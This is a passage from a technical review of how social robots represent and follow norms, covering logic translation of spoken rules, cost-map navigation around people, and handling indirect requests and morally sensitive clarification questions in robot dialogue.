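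Finally, the robot may be unable to detect anything that corresponds to "urgent". The formula G(¬u → ¬i) is then a correct translation that the robot cannot apply. If it treats every undetected condition as false, it will never consider anything urgent and will not interrupt a call even for a fire. A translator that can only choose from a fixed list of conditions makes this problem harder to notice, because it has to drop the word or substitute something listed, such as a gas alarm. The designer needs a further rule for what counts as urgent, for example smoke, a fall or a call for help.

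### Checking a translation

One way to check a formula is to translate it back into English. Schön and colleagues used a version of this check to clean their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 paraphrased sentences whose formulas were known, and a separate call to the same model translated each paraphrase back into a formula. They kept the 7,488 of 7,780 paraphrases that produced an equivalent formula. This removes some bad examples, but a bad paraphrase would still pass if the model misread "unless" in the same way both times. They did not measure how many errors the filter caught.

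A robot could instead read its paraphrase to the speaker, but the wording has to show which formula the translator chose. "I won't talk to people on the phone unless it's urgent" would fit all three formulas above, so it would not reveal a wrong choice. The speaker would object at once to "After the first emergency, I may interrupt calls whenever I like."

Example traces, which are short sequences of events, can separate the formulas more directly:

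| What happens | Each moment | Once | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is urgent at first. Then a fire starts and the robot interrupts a call. | allowed | violation | allowed |
| A fire starts and is put out. Later, with nothing urgent, the robot interrupts a call. | violation | depends on the start | allowed |

If nothing is urgent at the start of the second trace, that trace is also a violation under the "once" interpretation. A speaker who accepts the first trace and rejects the second has then identified "each moment" as the intended meaning without reading any logic.

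VLTL-Bench provides one good and one bad trace for each sentence, and a translation passes if it accepts the good one and rejects the bad one. The results suggest two traces can be too few. In the warehouse scenario, the models matched every phrase to the right condition in at most 13 per cent of sentences, yet 46.2 per cent of the best translator's formulas passed. Either the phrase scores were too strict or many wrong formulas passed. English and colleagues suggest feeding trace results back to the translator, but they leave this to future work.

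Running the translated rules is a stronger test when success is easy to recognize. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have a language model write rules for Soar, a long-established cognitive architecture, and revise them based on the results of running them. More than 86 per cent of the attempts produced working rules for a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. The puzzle has a definite solution, but a robot can complete its task and still break a social norm by interrupting a call.

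Somebody who knows what the speaker meant can catch errors that comparing formulas misses. For *T3 Planner* (2025), annotators familiar with formal methods checked Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations into signal temporal logic, but a library is unlikely to employ such an annotator. Asking the speaker is more practical, and *ClarifySTL* (2026) proposes an agent that clarifies requirements during translation. ConformalNL2LTL hands over to a human when a statistical measure of its confidence falls below a threshold set by the user. The handover happens only when the system is unsure, and a model can be confident about the wrong reading of "on the phone".

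*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes that a Soar agent check a language model's output against the agent's own knowledge of the situation and ask the person to confirm before acting. Such an agent could notice that it has no way to detect "urgent" and ask for examples. The paper reports small experiments on language understanding, but Lindes and Skiker had done little to connect a language model to their robot agent, so they have no results on whether these questions prevent mistakes.

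### The library norms in a librarian's words

The three library norms pose similar problems. In "Do not speak loudly here", the word "here" could refer to the reading room, the building or the spot where the librarian is standing. The translator has to choose one meaning, and the robot needs a condition for it.

In "Warn people aloud of danger, even here", the words "even here" mean that the warning takes priority over quiet. A translator into temporal logic could drop them and still produce a reasonable-looking formula, G(danger → warn). In defeasible deontic logic, they become a ranking of the warning rule above the quiet rule, but only if the translator handles this sentence together with the instruction to be quiet.

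Linear temporal logic has no deadlines, but a translator can work around this by using conditions that a clock makes true. Schön and colleagues do this for the mine rover, with conditions such as deadline_60 for leaving a blast zone within 60 seconds. "Bring a requested book within ten minutes" can likewise be written as G(requested → (¬deadline_600 U delivered)), which means that after a request, the 600-second clock must not run out before the book is delivered.

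## Social conventions as costs in robot navigation

Conventions of movement mostly go unspoken. A librarian may tell a robot to be quiet, but is unlikely to tell it how far to stay from a reader. People also follow these conventions only as far as the space allows, giving a stranger plenty of room in an empty hall but squeezing past in a narrow corridor. Designers therefore often represent the conventions as costs, like the cost of interrupting a conversation in the first section, and have the robot take the path with the lowest total cost.

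### The COMPANION planner

Rachel Kirby developed a planner of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper *COMPANION* (2009) introduced it, and Kirby (2010), in *Social Robot Navigation*, extended it. The name is short for "Constraint-Optimizing Method for Person-Acceptable Navigation". A mathematical function gives the cost of each convention at every step of a path. The planner multiplies the costs by weights and adds them up, roughly like this:

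path cost = sum over all steps of (w₁ × distance + w₂ × closeness to obstacles + w₃ × intrusion into personal space + w₄ × being on the wrong side + ...)

By default, the robot keeps to the right in a hallway. A designer can make it more or less polite by changing the cost weights, or replace a cost function to suit a culture with different conventions, such as keeping left.

The planner finds the lowest-cost path by searching a grid of positions with A*, a standard algorithm. A* always extends the partial path with the lowest sum of the cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. Because people move, the robot has to repeat the search constantly. Kirby, Simmons and Forlizzi (2009) sped up the search in *Variable Sized Grid Cells for Rapid Replanning in Dynamic Environments* by using small cells near the robot and larger ones farther away. The robot replans before it reaches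 the larger cells, so its next movement always follows a detailed plan. In simulation, the method ran in real time and produced paths comparable to those from a uniformly fine grid.

COMPANION applies the conventions when it plans the whole route, so the robot can change sides early or choose another corridor instead of swerving at the last moment. Kirby tested how people react to this by having a robot called Grace pass participants in a hallway. They interpreted its behaviour by human social norms and attributed different personalities to it depending on how socially it behaved, so leaving out a convention risks making a robot seem rude.

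Kirby also added constraints for escorting a person side by side. In simulation, the robot sped up or slowed down around corners to stay level with the person. At a narrow gap, it left the person's side, went through and returned. A strict rule to stay alongside would have stopped it there.

### The shape of personal space

The anthropologist Edward Hall founded proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them. He distinguished four zones by distance from a person: intimate (up to 45 centimetres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond that). Planners usually replace these circles with a bell-shaped cost, a Gaussian function, which they stretch in the direction the person is walking:

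cost = A × exp(−a²/2σₐ² − b²/2σ_b²)

Here a is the distance in front of or behind the person, b is the distance to the side, and A is the cost at the person's position. The two σ values determine how quickly the cost falls with distance, and σₐ is larger in front of the person than behind. Suppose A is 100, σₐ is 1.2 metres in front and 0.6 metres behind, and the σ for sideways distance is 0.6 metres. The cost is then 71 one metre in front of the person, but only 25 one metre to the side or behind. Like SONAR's fuzzy distance terms, the function has no sharp border.

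The evidence for stretching the bell-shaped cost in front of a person is mixed. Camara and Fox (2024) cite Hayduk's finding that personal space is egg-shaped and larger in front. But in the two experiments in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, robots passed people at different distances and on different sides, and people were less comfortable when the robot passed behind them than in front. The difference was greatest for a humanoid robot. A planner that uses only this stretched cost would therefore tend to send the robot behind people, where they were less comfortable with it.

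*A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007), by Sisbot and colleagues, combines a safety cost for closeness with a visibility cost for being outside the person's field of vision. The planner is also meant to produce "legible" paths that let people tell what the robot is doing. The visibility cost favors passing in front of the person, while the stretched bell favors passing behind, so if a designer uses both, their weights determine which the robot does.

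### The weight at which the choice flips

Suppose the library robot can take a direct path of 10 metres that passes half a metre from a seated reader, or a detour of 12 metres that passes at 1.5 metres. Each metre travelled costs 1. The reader has a round bell with σ = 0.6 metres, and its height is the weight w. Added up along the path, the bell contributes 1.06w to the direct path and 0.07w to the detour:

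| Weight w | Direct path | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 12.1 | direct path |
| 2 | 12.1 | 12.1 | nearly tied |
| 3 | 13.2 | 12.2 | detour |

The robot switches from the direct path to the detour at a weight w of about 2, where the direct path's extra cost, about 0.99w, equals the detour's two extra metres.

On an open floor, the robot can pass at any distance, so one might expect the gap to widen gradually as the weight rises. Lu (2014), in *Contextualized Robot Navigation*, shows that it jumps. In his model, a robot on a square grid has to reach a point directly behind a standing person. It can go straight through the person's position, or move a distance y to the side, go past and move back. If P is the cost per unit of distance, the second path costs this much more than the first:

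2Py − Aσ√(2π) × (1 − exp(−y²/2σ²))

The term 2Py is the cost of moving to the side and back, and the rest is the reduction in personal-space cost. When P is more than about 0.57 times A, the straight path has the lowest cost. Just below that ratio, the lowest-cost path jumps to about 1.6σ away from the person. With σ = 0.6 metres, the robot therefore heads either straight at the person or towards a point at least 95 centimetres to the side. Changing A alone cannot make the robot pass at half a metre, so the designer has to change σ as well.

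A separate ban on collisions would keep the robot from hitting anyone, but the robot might still pass uncomfortably close. Lu found the same kind of jump with a smoother planner and sensor data from a real robot, though at different ratios. In that test, raising A first moved the path away from the person, but a very high value brought it back. If the whole area around a person has a high cost, the extra distance traveled inside it can add more cost than the robot avoids by keeping away.

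In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, Lu wanted the robot to move to one side as soon as it detected someone. No setting of the bell-shaped cost that he tried achieved this, so he replaced it with a cost that fell linearly from 140 on the person's side of the corridor to 20 on the other. Because this cost applied along the whole corridor, the robot changed sides early.

### Layers for different contexts

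A cost map is a grid that stores the cost of entering each part of the floor. In a simple cost map, each cell holds a single number and no record of what produced it. Suppose a cell is marked as an obstacle, but the laser scanner now detects free space there. The obstacle may have been a person who has left, or a glass wall that the laser cannot detect. The program should clear the cell if it was a person and keep it if it was a glass wall, but it cannot distinguish the two cases because the number is the same in both.

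Lu's layered cost map stores walls, sensed obstacles, personal space and the convention of keeping right in separate layers. At each update, the layers first determine how much of the map has changed, then write their values into a master map in a fixed order. Depending on its settings, a layer can replace the value already there, add to it, or keep the larger of the two. This design became the default in the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of robot software.

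A designer can switch a layer on or off without changing the others, which gives the robot a form of norm activation for movement. Students at Oregon State University plan to build an interface that would let a user click on a child's room on a floor plan and make it private from 1 to 3 pm. The robot would then route itself around the room.

The robot can switch that layer using only a clock, but other conventions depend on what people are doing. Lu leaves open how a robot should choose its layers automatically. His maps also represent only the present moment, so the planner treats a door that will open again in ten seconds the same as a wall.

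### What a price leaves out

Lu quotes Kirby's view that "human social conventions are tendencies, rather than strict rules", and costs suit tendencies well. Under a rule to stay 1.2 metres away, a gap of 1.1 metres and a gap of 10 centimetres are the same violation. With a cost, the smaller gap is much worse, and the robot can accept the larger one to avoid a long detour.

Rights are harder to represent. If a reader has booked a private study room, a cost for entering it only determines how long a detour the robot will take to leave the reader alone. A cost map, like the cleaning robot's formulas, has no record of permissions.

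A total cost also doesn't show why the robot chose its path. If the costs are kept in separate layers, a program could at least work out that personal space contributed most to the cost of the rejected path, but it could not explain why the reader would have minded that path.

No finite cost can ban an action absolutely, because enough small costs can always outweigh it. A path cost adds up over every moment, whereas the robustness of a timed formula depends on its worst moment. Suppose one route passes eight readers, each at a cost of 4, and another of the same length goes through a room where a counsellor is talking to a client, at a cost of 30. Passing the readers costs 32, so the robot goes through the counselling room. Raising the room's cost to 300 prevents this until the other route has more than 75 readers.

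Small costs can also add up and effectively close a path. If 20 people in a hall each add a cost equal to 3 metres of travel, the robot will take a detour of up to 60 metres, even if none of them would have minded it passing.

The cleaning robot's weights had the same weakness. Strict priorities like the shopping robot's would remove it, but the robot would then take a detour of any length to avoid the slightest breach of the more important norm.

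### Hard limits and a blocked corridor

Planners can rule out some positions altogether. In the Robot Operating System's cost maps, the two highest values, 253 and 254, mark places where the robot would collide with something. The planner never routes the robot through these cells, however long the detour, and treats every lower value as a soft cost.

Marking a person's intimate zone in the same way can leave a robot stuck in a narrow corridor. Lu's corridor is 1.5 metres wide and his robot is 67 centimetres wide. If a person standing against the wall takes up half a metre, at most 33 centimetres remain between them and the robot. With a hard limit of 45 centimetres, the planner finds no path until the person moves, whereas a soft cost lets the robot drive past close to the opposite wall.

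Lu therefore used soft costs for personal space and kept hard limits for collisions. Designers still have to decide what a robot should do when hard limits together block every path.

### NaviWM's four levels

Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, solve this by dropping limits in a fixed order. Their system, NaviWM, guides a language model that chooses the robot's movements. It states four requirements in first-order logic, which can express conditions on every person in the scene:

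- **Activity:** the robot keeps the distance that suits what each person is doing, such as walking, talking or standing.
- **Distance:** it keeps a general minimum distance from everyone.
- **Collision:** it does not touch anyone.
- **Time:** it arrives before a deadline.

NaviWM first looks for an action that meets four requirements: a general distance from humans, a distance for activities, collision avoidance and a deadline. The general distance requirement is ∀R, H: DIST(R, H) ≥ d_min + ρ_R + ρ_H, where R is a robot, H is a human, d_min is the minimum gap between them and the ρ values are their radii. If no action meets all four requirements, NaviWM drops the general distance. If that fails, it restores the general distance and drops the one for activities, and finally it drops both. It keeps collision avoidance and the deadline at every level.

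Wang and colleagues join the four levels with "or" in one formula. Any action that meets all four requirements also meets the last two, avoiding collisions and arriving on time, so the formula as a whole requires only those two. The social norms affect the robot's behavior only because the program tries the strictest level first. Since the deadline is never dropped, a robot that is running late will intrude on personal space rather than arrive late.

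NaviWM describes each person's position, speed and activity in sentences. The language model does the reasoning itself, following steps in a prompt to estimate collisions, check the requirements and select an action. If an action fails the collision check, the program moves to the next level. At the last level, it carries out the action whether or not it passes, so even the ban on collisions is not absolute.

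In simulation, the robot had to reach a goal among 5 or 10 moving people. Wang and colleagues counted uncomfortable encounters, such as entering someone's personal space, and violations of the distances for activities:

| Planner | People | Success rate | Uncomfortable encounters | Activity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 5 | 0.6 | 62 | 89 |
| NaviWM with GPT-5 | 5 | 1.0 | 51 | 71 |
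| GPT-5 alone | 10 | 0.4 | 87 | 170 |
| NaviWM with GPT-5 | 10 | 0.8 | 72 | 185 |
| GPT-4o alone | 5 | 0.3 | 41 | 45 |
| NaviWM with GPT-4o | 5 | 0.6 | 81 | 65 |
| GPT-4o alone | 10 | 0.3 | 70 | 115 |
| NaviWM with GPT-4o | 10 | 0.6 | 87 | 173 |

NaviWM clearly helped the robot reach its goal, although every success rate is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests as few as ten runs per setting. The evidence that it reduced norm violations is weaker. With ten people, activity violations rose for all three language models that the researchers combined with NaviWM, although the abstract reports fewer violations "especially in crowded environments". With GPT-4o, both kinds of violation rose in both settings.

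Wang and colleagues attribute the rise for GPT-5 to exposure, because without NaviWM the robot often failed early and had less time to disturb people. Their figures support this, as GPT-5's activity violations per metre fell by 17 per cent with ten people. For GPT-4o, violations per metre rose by 32 per cent, though violations per second fell by 37 per cent because the robot moved more slowly.

NaviWM also ran with GPT-5 on a four-legged robot and a TurtleBot. The language model was too slow for direct control, so it issued ten movements at a time, and the robot repeated the latest ones with decreasing strength while it waited for more. To save time, these demonstrations used only the strictest level, so they did not test the gradual relaxation of norms, which is the system's main idea.

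### Counting violations and asking people

Raw violation counts can make a failing robot look good. In Wang and colleagues' test, the small language model LLaMA-8B never reached the goal, yet with five people it had 7 uncomfortable encounters and 13 activity violations, the fewest of any planner. A robot that stays away from everyone scores very well on both measures. Researchers therefore need to report violations together with success, and relative to the time or distance travelled near people.

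The usefulness of a count based on a distance threshold also depends on whether the threshold matches what people mind. In the passing experiments, comfort rose with distance, which supports distance as a measure in general, but a circular threshold ignores which side the robot passes on. Wang and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate their robot's behaviour.

Lu tested his corridor cost on thirty people, who carried boxes along a corridor while a robot drove towards them using either the standard planner or the social one. For about half of them, the robot also alternated between looking at the person and looking ahead. Lu expected people to walk faster past the social robot because they would be able to tell where it was going. Neither the planner (p = 0.43) nor the gaze (p = 0.27) significantly affected walking speed, and the questionnaire showed no significant differences.

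The abstract of Lu's dissertation nevertheless reports that altered cost maps had a significant effect on the interaction. Lu calculated that the study had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting differences of the size he observed, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It did find that people walked faster when the robot was parked (1.25 against 1.18 metres per second), so judging robots by walking speed alone would favour one that stayed still.

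Distance and speed also don't capture how people interpret the robot's movements. Lu tried having the robot look at people constantly, which seemed "creepy". He also cites a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a hospital delivery robot that bumped into people and made staff feel "disrespected", a problem that persisted for up to three years. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues propose judging navigation by social norms, perceived safety and legibility. They asked participants to watch four videos of a robot in a hallway. A robot that keeps a perfect distance can still do badly on legibility if it changes sides too late for people to understand what it is doing.

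### The library norms on a cost map

Most of the quiet norm concerns speech, so it does not belong on a cost map. A layer could assign the reading room a higher cost for a robot with noisy wheels, but the robot's speaking volume needs a separate control.

A path cost cannot give the robot the goal of warning a reader about a falling shelf. Once another part of the software sets that goal, the planner can find a route to the reader. The designer should then switch off the personal-space layer, or the robot may delay the warning by taking a detour to keep its distance from people.

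A cost per metre lets the book norm affect the route, but it does not create a deadline. At half a metre per second, the robot can travel 300 metres in the ten minutes allowed. A path of 301 metres makes the book late but costs only slightly more than one of 299. A hard time limit like NaviWM's fixes this, but if the only route under 300 metres passes close to a row of readers, the robot will disturb all of them to deliver one book on time.

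## Politeness norms and indirect requests in robot dialogue

People rarely state the conventions of speech. "Could you deliver the package?" is literally a yes-or-no question about the robot's abilities, but by convention it is a request. Linguists call such a sentence an indirect speech act. People use indirect speech acts largely to be polite, since a question leaves the listener more room to decline than an order does. A robot needs these conventions to understand what people want from it and to ask for help without being rude. Between 2013 and 2017, Gordon Briggs, Tom Williams and Matthias Scheutz wrote some of these conventions into DIARC as rules.

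### From an utterance to an intention

Some indirect requests are so common that a robot can look up their meaning, but others take more reasoning. For example, "Alice wants the floor swept" is a request only if the listener sweeps floors for Alice. *A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) describes an approach that uses stored rules for the conventional forms and a planner for the rest.

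A stored rule connects an utterance form and a context with an intended meaning. Williams, Núñez and colleagues (2014), in *A Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Approach to Understanding Indirect Speech Acts*, added a belief interval to each rule:

utterance ∧ context →[α, β] intention

As with graded norms, α is the belief and β is the plausibility. The interval is useful because "I'd love some cake" is sometimes a request and sometimes just a remark.

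The context includes what the speaker believes. When Jim tells a robot "I need coffee," he is probably placing an order if he thinks the robot is a barista, even if he is mistaken, but probably not if he doesn't think so, even if the robot can make coffee. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* likewise formalizes the speaker's beliefs and intentions that give a sentence an indirect meaning.

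Williams, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Going Beyond Literal Command-Based Instructions*, demonstrated the rules on a PR2 robot in a search-and-rescue task. Jim tells the robot, "Commander Z needs a medical kit." Two pairs of rules apply to sentences of the form "X needs Y":

- If the speaker believes that the robot is their subordinate, they want it to bring Y to X. They are not asking where Y is.
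- If the speaker believes that they are the robot's subordinate, they want to know where Y is. They are not asking the robot to bring it.

Each of the four rules has a belief of 0.80. When the robot has heard the sentence clearly, it reaches these conclusions:

| Whom Jim considers the subordinate | "Bring the kit" | "Where is the kit?" | λ | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the robot | [0.88, 0.95] | [0.05, 0.12] | 0.49 | fetches the kit |
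| himself | [0.05, 0.12] | [0.88, 0.95] | 0.49 | says that it is in the break room |
| unclear | [0.47, 0.67] | [0.33, 0.54] | 0.01 | asks which of the two he wants |

The score λ determines whether the robot asks for clarification:

λ = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q, with p = β / (1 + β − α) and q = (1 − α) / (1 + β − α)

Here β is the plausibility of an interpretation and 1 − α is the plausibility of its opposite. Dividing each by 1 + β − α gives p and q, which add up to 1. The score is 1 if the robot is certain either way and 0 if both possibilities are equally plausible. The robot asks for clarification if the score is below 0.1. It applies the same test to whether it heard the sentence, so if that interval is [0.31, 0.81], it first asks whether Jim said that Commander Z needs a medkit.

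### Problems with the numbers

The threshold is the same however serious a mistake would be. Suppose the robot has heard Jim's answer to its question only moderately well. If he said he would like to know where to find a kit, the interval is [0.52, 1] and λ is 0.09, so the robot asks again, even though it would only have to speak a sentence. If he said "Bring him one", the interval is [0.55, 1] and λ is 0.11, so it makes the trip without checking. Williams and colleagues suggest that a designer could raise the threshold, but the robot would then also ask more questions when mistakes are harmless.

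The published beliefs are also hard to reproduce. The paper's formula calculates the belief in a conclusion by multiplying the beliefs in the sentence, the context and the rule. With moderate hearing, the belief that Jim said the sentence is 0.62, so the first rule should give 0.62 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.40. The evidence against this interpretation should lower that further, and the robot would then ask. The paper instead reports 0.88, which is higher than the robot's belief that Jim said the sentence, and does not show how it reached this figure.

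The formula used to apply a rule strongly affects what such systems conclude. The 2014 paper compares two formulas in a case where the robot is almost certain that Jim does not take it for a barista (its belief that he does is 0.002). The first still gives a belief of 0.99 that he is ordering coffee. The second gives the interval [0.002, 0.99], so the robot asks a question. Williams and colleagues chose the second.

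Designers supply the initial intervals, but people can correct them. In one example, a correction of [0.5, 0.9] changes a rule's interval from [0.8, 0.8] to [0.53, 1]. *DS Theoretic Learning of ISA Comprehension Norms* continues this work by having the robot learn such rules.

### How often people ask indirectly

These rules would be unnecessary if people gave robots only direct orders. *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018) tested whether they do, using 49 participants and a small wheeled robot that a hidden operator controlled. Some participants ordered three courses from the robot, which acted as a waiter. Others had it knock down three towers of cans, a task with no established etiquette.

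The robot understood indirect requests from half of the participants and took those from the other half literally. When it took them literally, it answered "Could I get a salad?" by confirming that this was allowed, and "I need a salad" by thanking the person for the interesting fact. Then it asked for the order again.

Of the 295 utterances about the task, 52 per cent were indirect. This figure is somewhat inflated, because every misunderstood request led to another attempt. The average share per participant was 46 per cent overall, 75 per cent for the restaurant and 16 per cent for the towers. In their discussion, Williams and colleagues also give 69 per cent as the rate for the restaurant, but in their results 69 per cent is the share of all participants who made at least one indirect request.

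People adapted to the robot that took them literally. The median share of indirect requests was 40 per cent with this robot and 100 per cent with the one that understood such requests. Some people adapted very slowly. One diner made about ten indirect requests for water before "My order is water" worked, and then used the same form for cake and noodles. The median number of utterances needed for the three orders was six with the literal robot and four with the other.

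The abstract emphasises that people keep using indirect requests with a robot that fails to understand them. The more cautious conclusion in the discussion is that the data do not show that people *prefer* to do so, since they might have used direct commands from the start if told that only these would work. Seven participants, all of whom had met the literal robot, said they would be more direct next time. One planned to speak "very literally, not like a human".

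Participants did not consider direct commands rude, giving them a median appropriateness rating of 10 out of 10, with no significant difference between the two tasks. But they rated questions such as "Could I get X?" at 9.5 in the restaurant task and 1 in the tower task. People in the restaurant task may therefore have been following a familiar script more than trying to spare the robot's feelings.

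Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) report that their mechanisms can handle every form of indirect request that occurred in their experiments, as well as other common requests. In *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), 36 people worked with a robot on three tabletop tasks, again with hidden operators. Those whose robot understood indirect requests trusted it more, found it more human-like and rated the team more highly. In interviews, however, participants said the value of such requests depended on the task.

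### Choosing how to ask

A robot that needs help must instead put an intention into words. In the 2013 paper, a cleaning robot needs Bob to sweep the floor. Its planner first determines what to say by looking for a speech act that would give Bob this goal. Under one of its rules, a janitor adopts the goal of sweeping a place if their supervisor wants it swept. If the robot is Bob's manager, its request is enough. If it is a co-worker, its request doesn't oblige Bob to sweep, but telling him that their supervisor, Alice, wants the floor swept does.

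The robot then chooses how to word its message. Each wording rule has a number for how much the wording threatens the listener's "face", a term from politeness theory for the public image that a person wants others to respect. Direct commands have a high number, and questions and statements have a low one. The robot uses the most direct wording whose number is below a limit set by the context. The limit is higher in a workplace that values directness.

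| Robot's relation to Bob | Politeness expected | Directness expected |
|---|---|---|
| manager | "Can you sweep the floor?" | "Sweep the floor." |
| co-worker | "Alice wants the floor swept." | "Alice wants the floor swept." |

The manager's choices are plausible, but the co-worker's are less so. Colleagues often ask each other for help with "Can you ...?", and Bob might resent a robot that mentions the boss instead. The model rules out this question because it is built on the assumption that people help only when they are obliged to. Briggs and Scheutz present these cases as a demonstration and did not ask people to judge how the sentences sound.

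The 2015 system uses the same rules for speaking as for understanding. To express an intention, it runs each rule backwards to get the utterance that would convey this intention in the present context. It then runs this candidate forwards through all the rules to find out what else a listener would infer, and lowers the candidate's score if the robot does not believe one of these implications. The robot can then choose the candidate with the highest belief. To clarify what Jim meant, for example, the robot asks "Would you like to know where to find a medkit?", followed by the alternative, instead of a blunt "Tell me what you want."

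This method assumes that the listener follows the same rules as the robot, although a designer can store separate rules for different people. It can detect an unwanted implication only if somebody has written a rule for it.

People's answers may also be indirect. Suppose the robot asks Bob whether he knows where the mailroom is, and he replies, "Follow me." This does not answer the question, so the robot searches its other plans for reaching the mailroom and switches to one that begins with Bob telling it to follow him. If no plan contained Bob's action, the robot would conclude that he had misunderstood and explain its goal. Briggs and Scheutz tested this in simulation, with a second simulated robot playing Bob.

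### Answering both meanings

A robot that understands an indirect request must still choose how to reply. Briggs and Scheutz (2017), in *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately*, cite psychological studies in which people found replies more polite when they addressed both the literal question and the request, as in "Yes. Here you go" rather than just "Here you go." The literal question may also be sincere, because a customer who asks "Can you get me a coffee?" may not know whether the robot serves coffee.

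Their rules therefore store the literal and the intended meaning separately. The literal meaning of "Can you stop?" is that the speaker wants to know whether the robot can stop, and the intended meaning is that the speaker wants it to stop. In a demonstration, a Nao robot said "Yes" and then stopped turning. When someone asked whether it had a name, it said that it did and gave the name.

Answering the two meanings in sequence can seem contradictory if the answers differ. A busy robot that is asked for a glass of water might say, "Yes. Sorry, I am busy," which sounds like an acceptance followed by a refusal. The program therefore records whether its first answer was positive or negative, and inserts a "but" if the second contradicts it: "Yes. But now I am busy with a higher priority task."

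Requests like "Would you mind getting off my foot?" need separate treatment because answering the literal question with "no" is superfluous and answering "yes" is rude. The designer enters the request as both the literal and the intended meaning of the phrase, so the robot responds only to the request.

Briggs and Scheutz would prefer a robot that prepares both answers and then weighs correctness, informativeness, brevity and politeness according to the setting. For example, it could give more weight to politeness as a museum guide and to brevity in a trained team. They had not built this version or tested the existing replies on users.

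### Questions that imply willingness

A robot's questions can also imply things nobody intended. If someone asks a robot to hide another reader's bag and it replies, "Which bag?", it sounds willing to do it. Refusing later does not fully correct this impression. If a robot told to punch "the student" asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?", and then refuses to punch Alice, it has still not ruled out punching Bob.

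In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams use the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation to explain this impression. Cooperative speakers ask only for relevant information that they need. The student's name would be irrelevant if the robot were going to refuse anyway, so when it asks, listeners assume that the answer matters. Earlier studies had found that such questions also made people themselves see the requested act as more permissible.

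DIARC used to ask such questions before it checked any norms, and Jackson and Williams reverse the order. For each possible interpretation of a command, the program makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge about the world and simulates the action in it. It rejects the interpretation if the action fails the goal manager's usual checks. What the robot says then depends on how many interpretations are left:

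| Command | Acceptable interpretations | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notebook (red or green) | 2 | asks which one |
| Get the vase (plastic or fragile) | 1 | says that it assumes the plastic one, explains why it cannot get the other, and acts |
| Destroy the notebook (red or green) | 0 | explains why it cannot destroy either |

If there were three vases and one was forbidden, the robot would ask only about the other two. When only one interpretation remains, acting on it without asking saves time, and the robot has already checked that the action is permissible. But the person may have meant a vase the robot cannot see. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

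In their experiment, 80 people each watched one of two videos in which a man alone in an office tells a Pepper robot to steal "the cash box". In one, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. The Bayes factor gives how many times better the data fit the predicted difference than no difference:

| Prediction for the robot that refuses | Bayes factor |
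|---|---|
| Viewers consider it more intelligent | 798 |
| Viewers consider its reply more appropriate | 7,691 |
| Viewers are less likely to think that it would find the theft permissible | 12,924 |
| Viewers themselves find it less permissible for the robot to comply | 18.7 |

The evidence is strong for all four predictions. The last is the most worrying for designers because it concerns the viewers' own judgement. But the experiment had no group that saw neither reply, so it cannot show whether the question weakened the norm against stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

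The first video also ends before Pepper could refuse, although the old program would have refused once the man chose a box. Jackson and Williams doubt that a late refusal would remove all of the difference, but they did not test this. The experiment covered only a command with no acceptable interpretation, where any robot that refused at once would presumably have done as well. How people react when a robot silently drops the forbidden options from its question remains open, as does the right tone for a refusal, because a blunt one can also reduce people's sympathy for the robot.

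### What language models change

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues used hidden operators because they thought algorithms could not yet handle indirect requests well enough. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, generated the robot's replies and chose its movements. The researchers wrote prompts with examples instead of a rule for each form of request. An experimenter could take over if something went wrong.

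Thirty-two people stocked a shop shelf with the robot and prepared a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. Depending on the group, the robot interpreted requests either correctly or in a plausible but wrong way, and it either confirmed its interpretation before acting or acted without confirming. A second, scripted robot also made indirect requests so that every participant saw how the first robot handled them.

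People found the interaction easiest when the robot understood correctly and acted without asking. When it acted on a wrong interpretation, they had to notice and correct the mistake. In the medical task, participants valued explicit confirmation more. This suggests that a robot should consider both its uncertainty and the possible harm when deciding whether to ask, whereas the 2015 threshold uses only uncertainty. Each group had only about eight people. The robot that confirmed also described objects more precisely, so confirmation may not explain the whole effect.

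The study shows that a general model can run such a dialogue without a hand-written list of forms. It does not measure how well GPT-4o understands indirect requests, because the prompts specified when it should misunderstand. Working without a list matters for remarks such as "It's dark in here", an example from Zhang and colleagues. In the evening it may be a request to turn on the lamp, and in the morning to open the curtains. A designer could write rules for these two cases, but not for every remark of this kind.

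Explicit rules still have the advantage of leaving a record of why the robot acted. If the PR2 wrongly fetches the medical kit, its designer can look up which rule applied and find that the robot believed Jim considered it his subordinate. The designer can then correct this belief without changing the rule. A language model can also be prompted for a reason, but it generates that text anew, so the reason may not match what produced the action.

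The two methods can also be combined. Jackson and Williams' program takes a set of possible interpretations, which a language model could supply. The program would then check each one against stored norms before the robot spoke. If the model misunderstood a request, the robot could still do something permissible that the person hadn't asked for, but it would not offer a choice between two forbidden actions.

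### The library norms in conversation

A reader may remind the robot of the quiet norm by saying, "This is a library." Taken literally, the sentence states a fact that the robot already has stored. A rule could give the sentence its intended meaning, "lower your voice", if the robot is speaking loudly. The rule should not apply if a visitor at the entrance says the same sentence to a friend.

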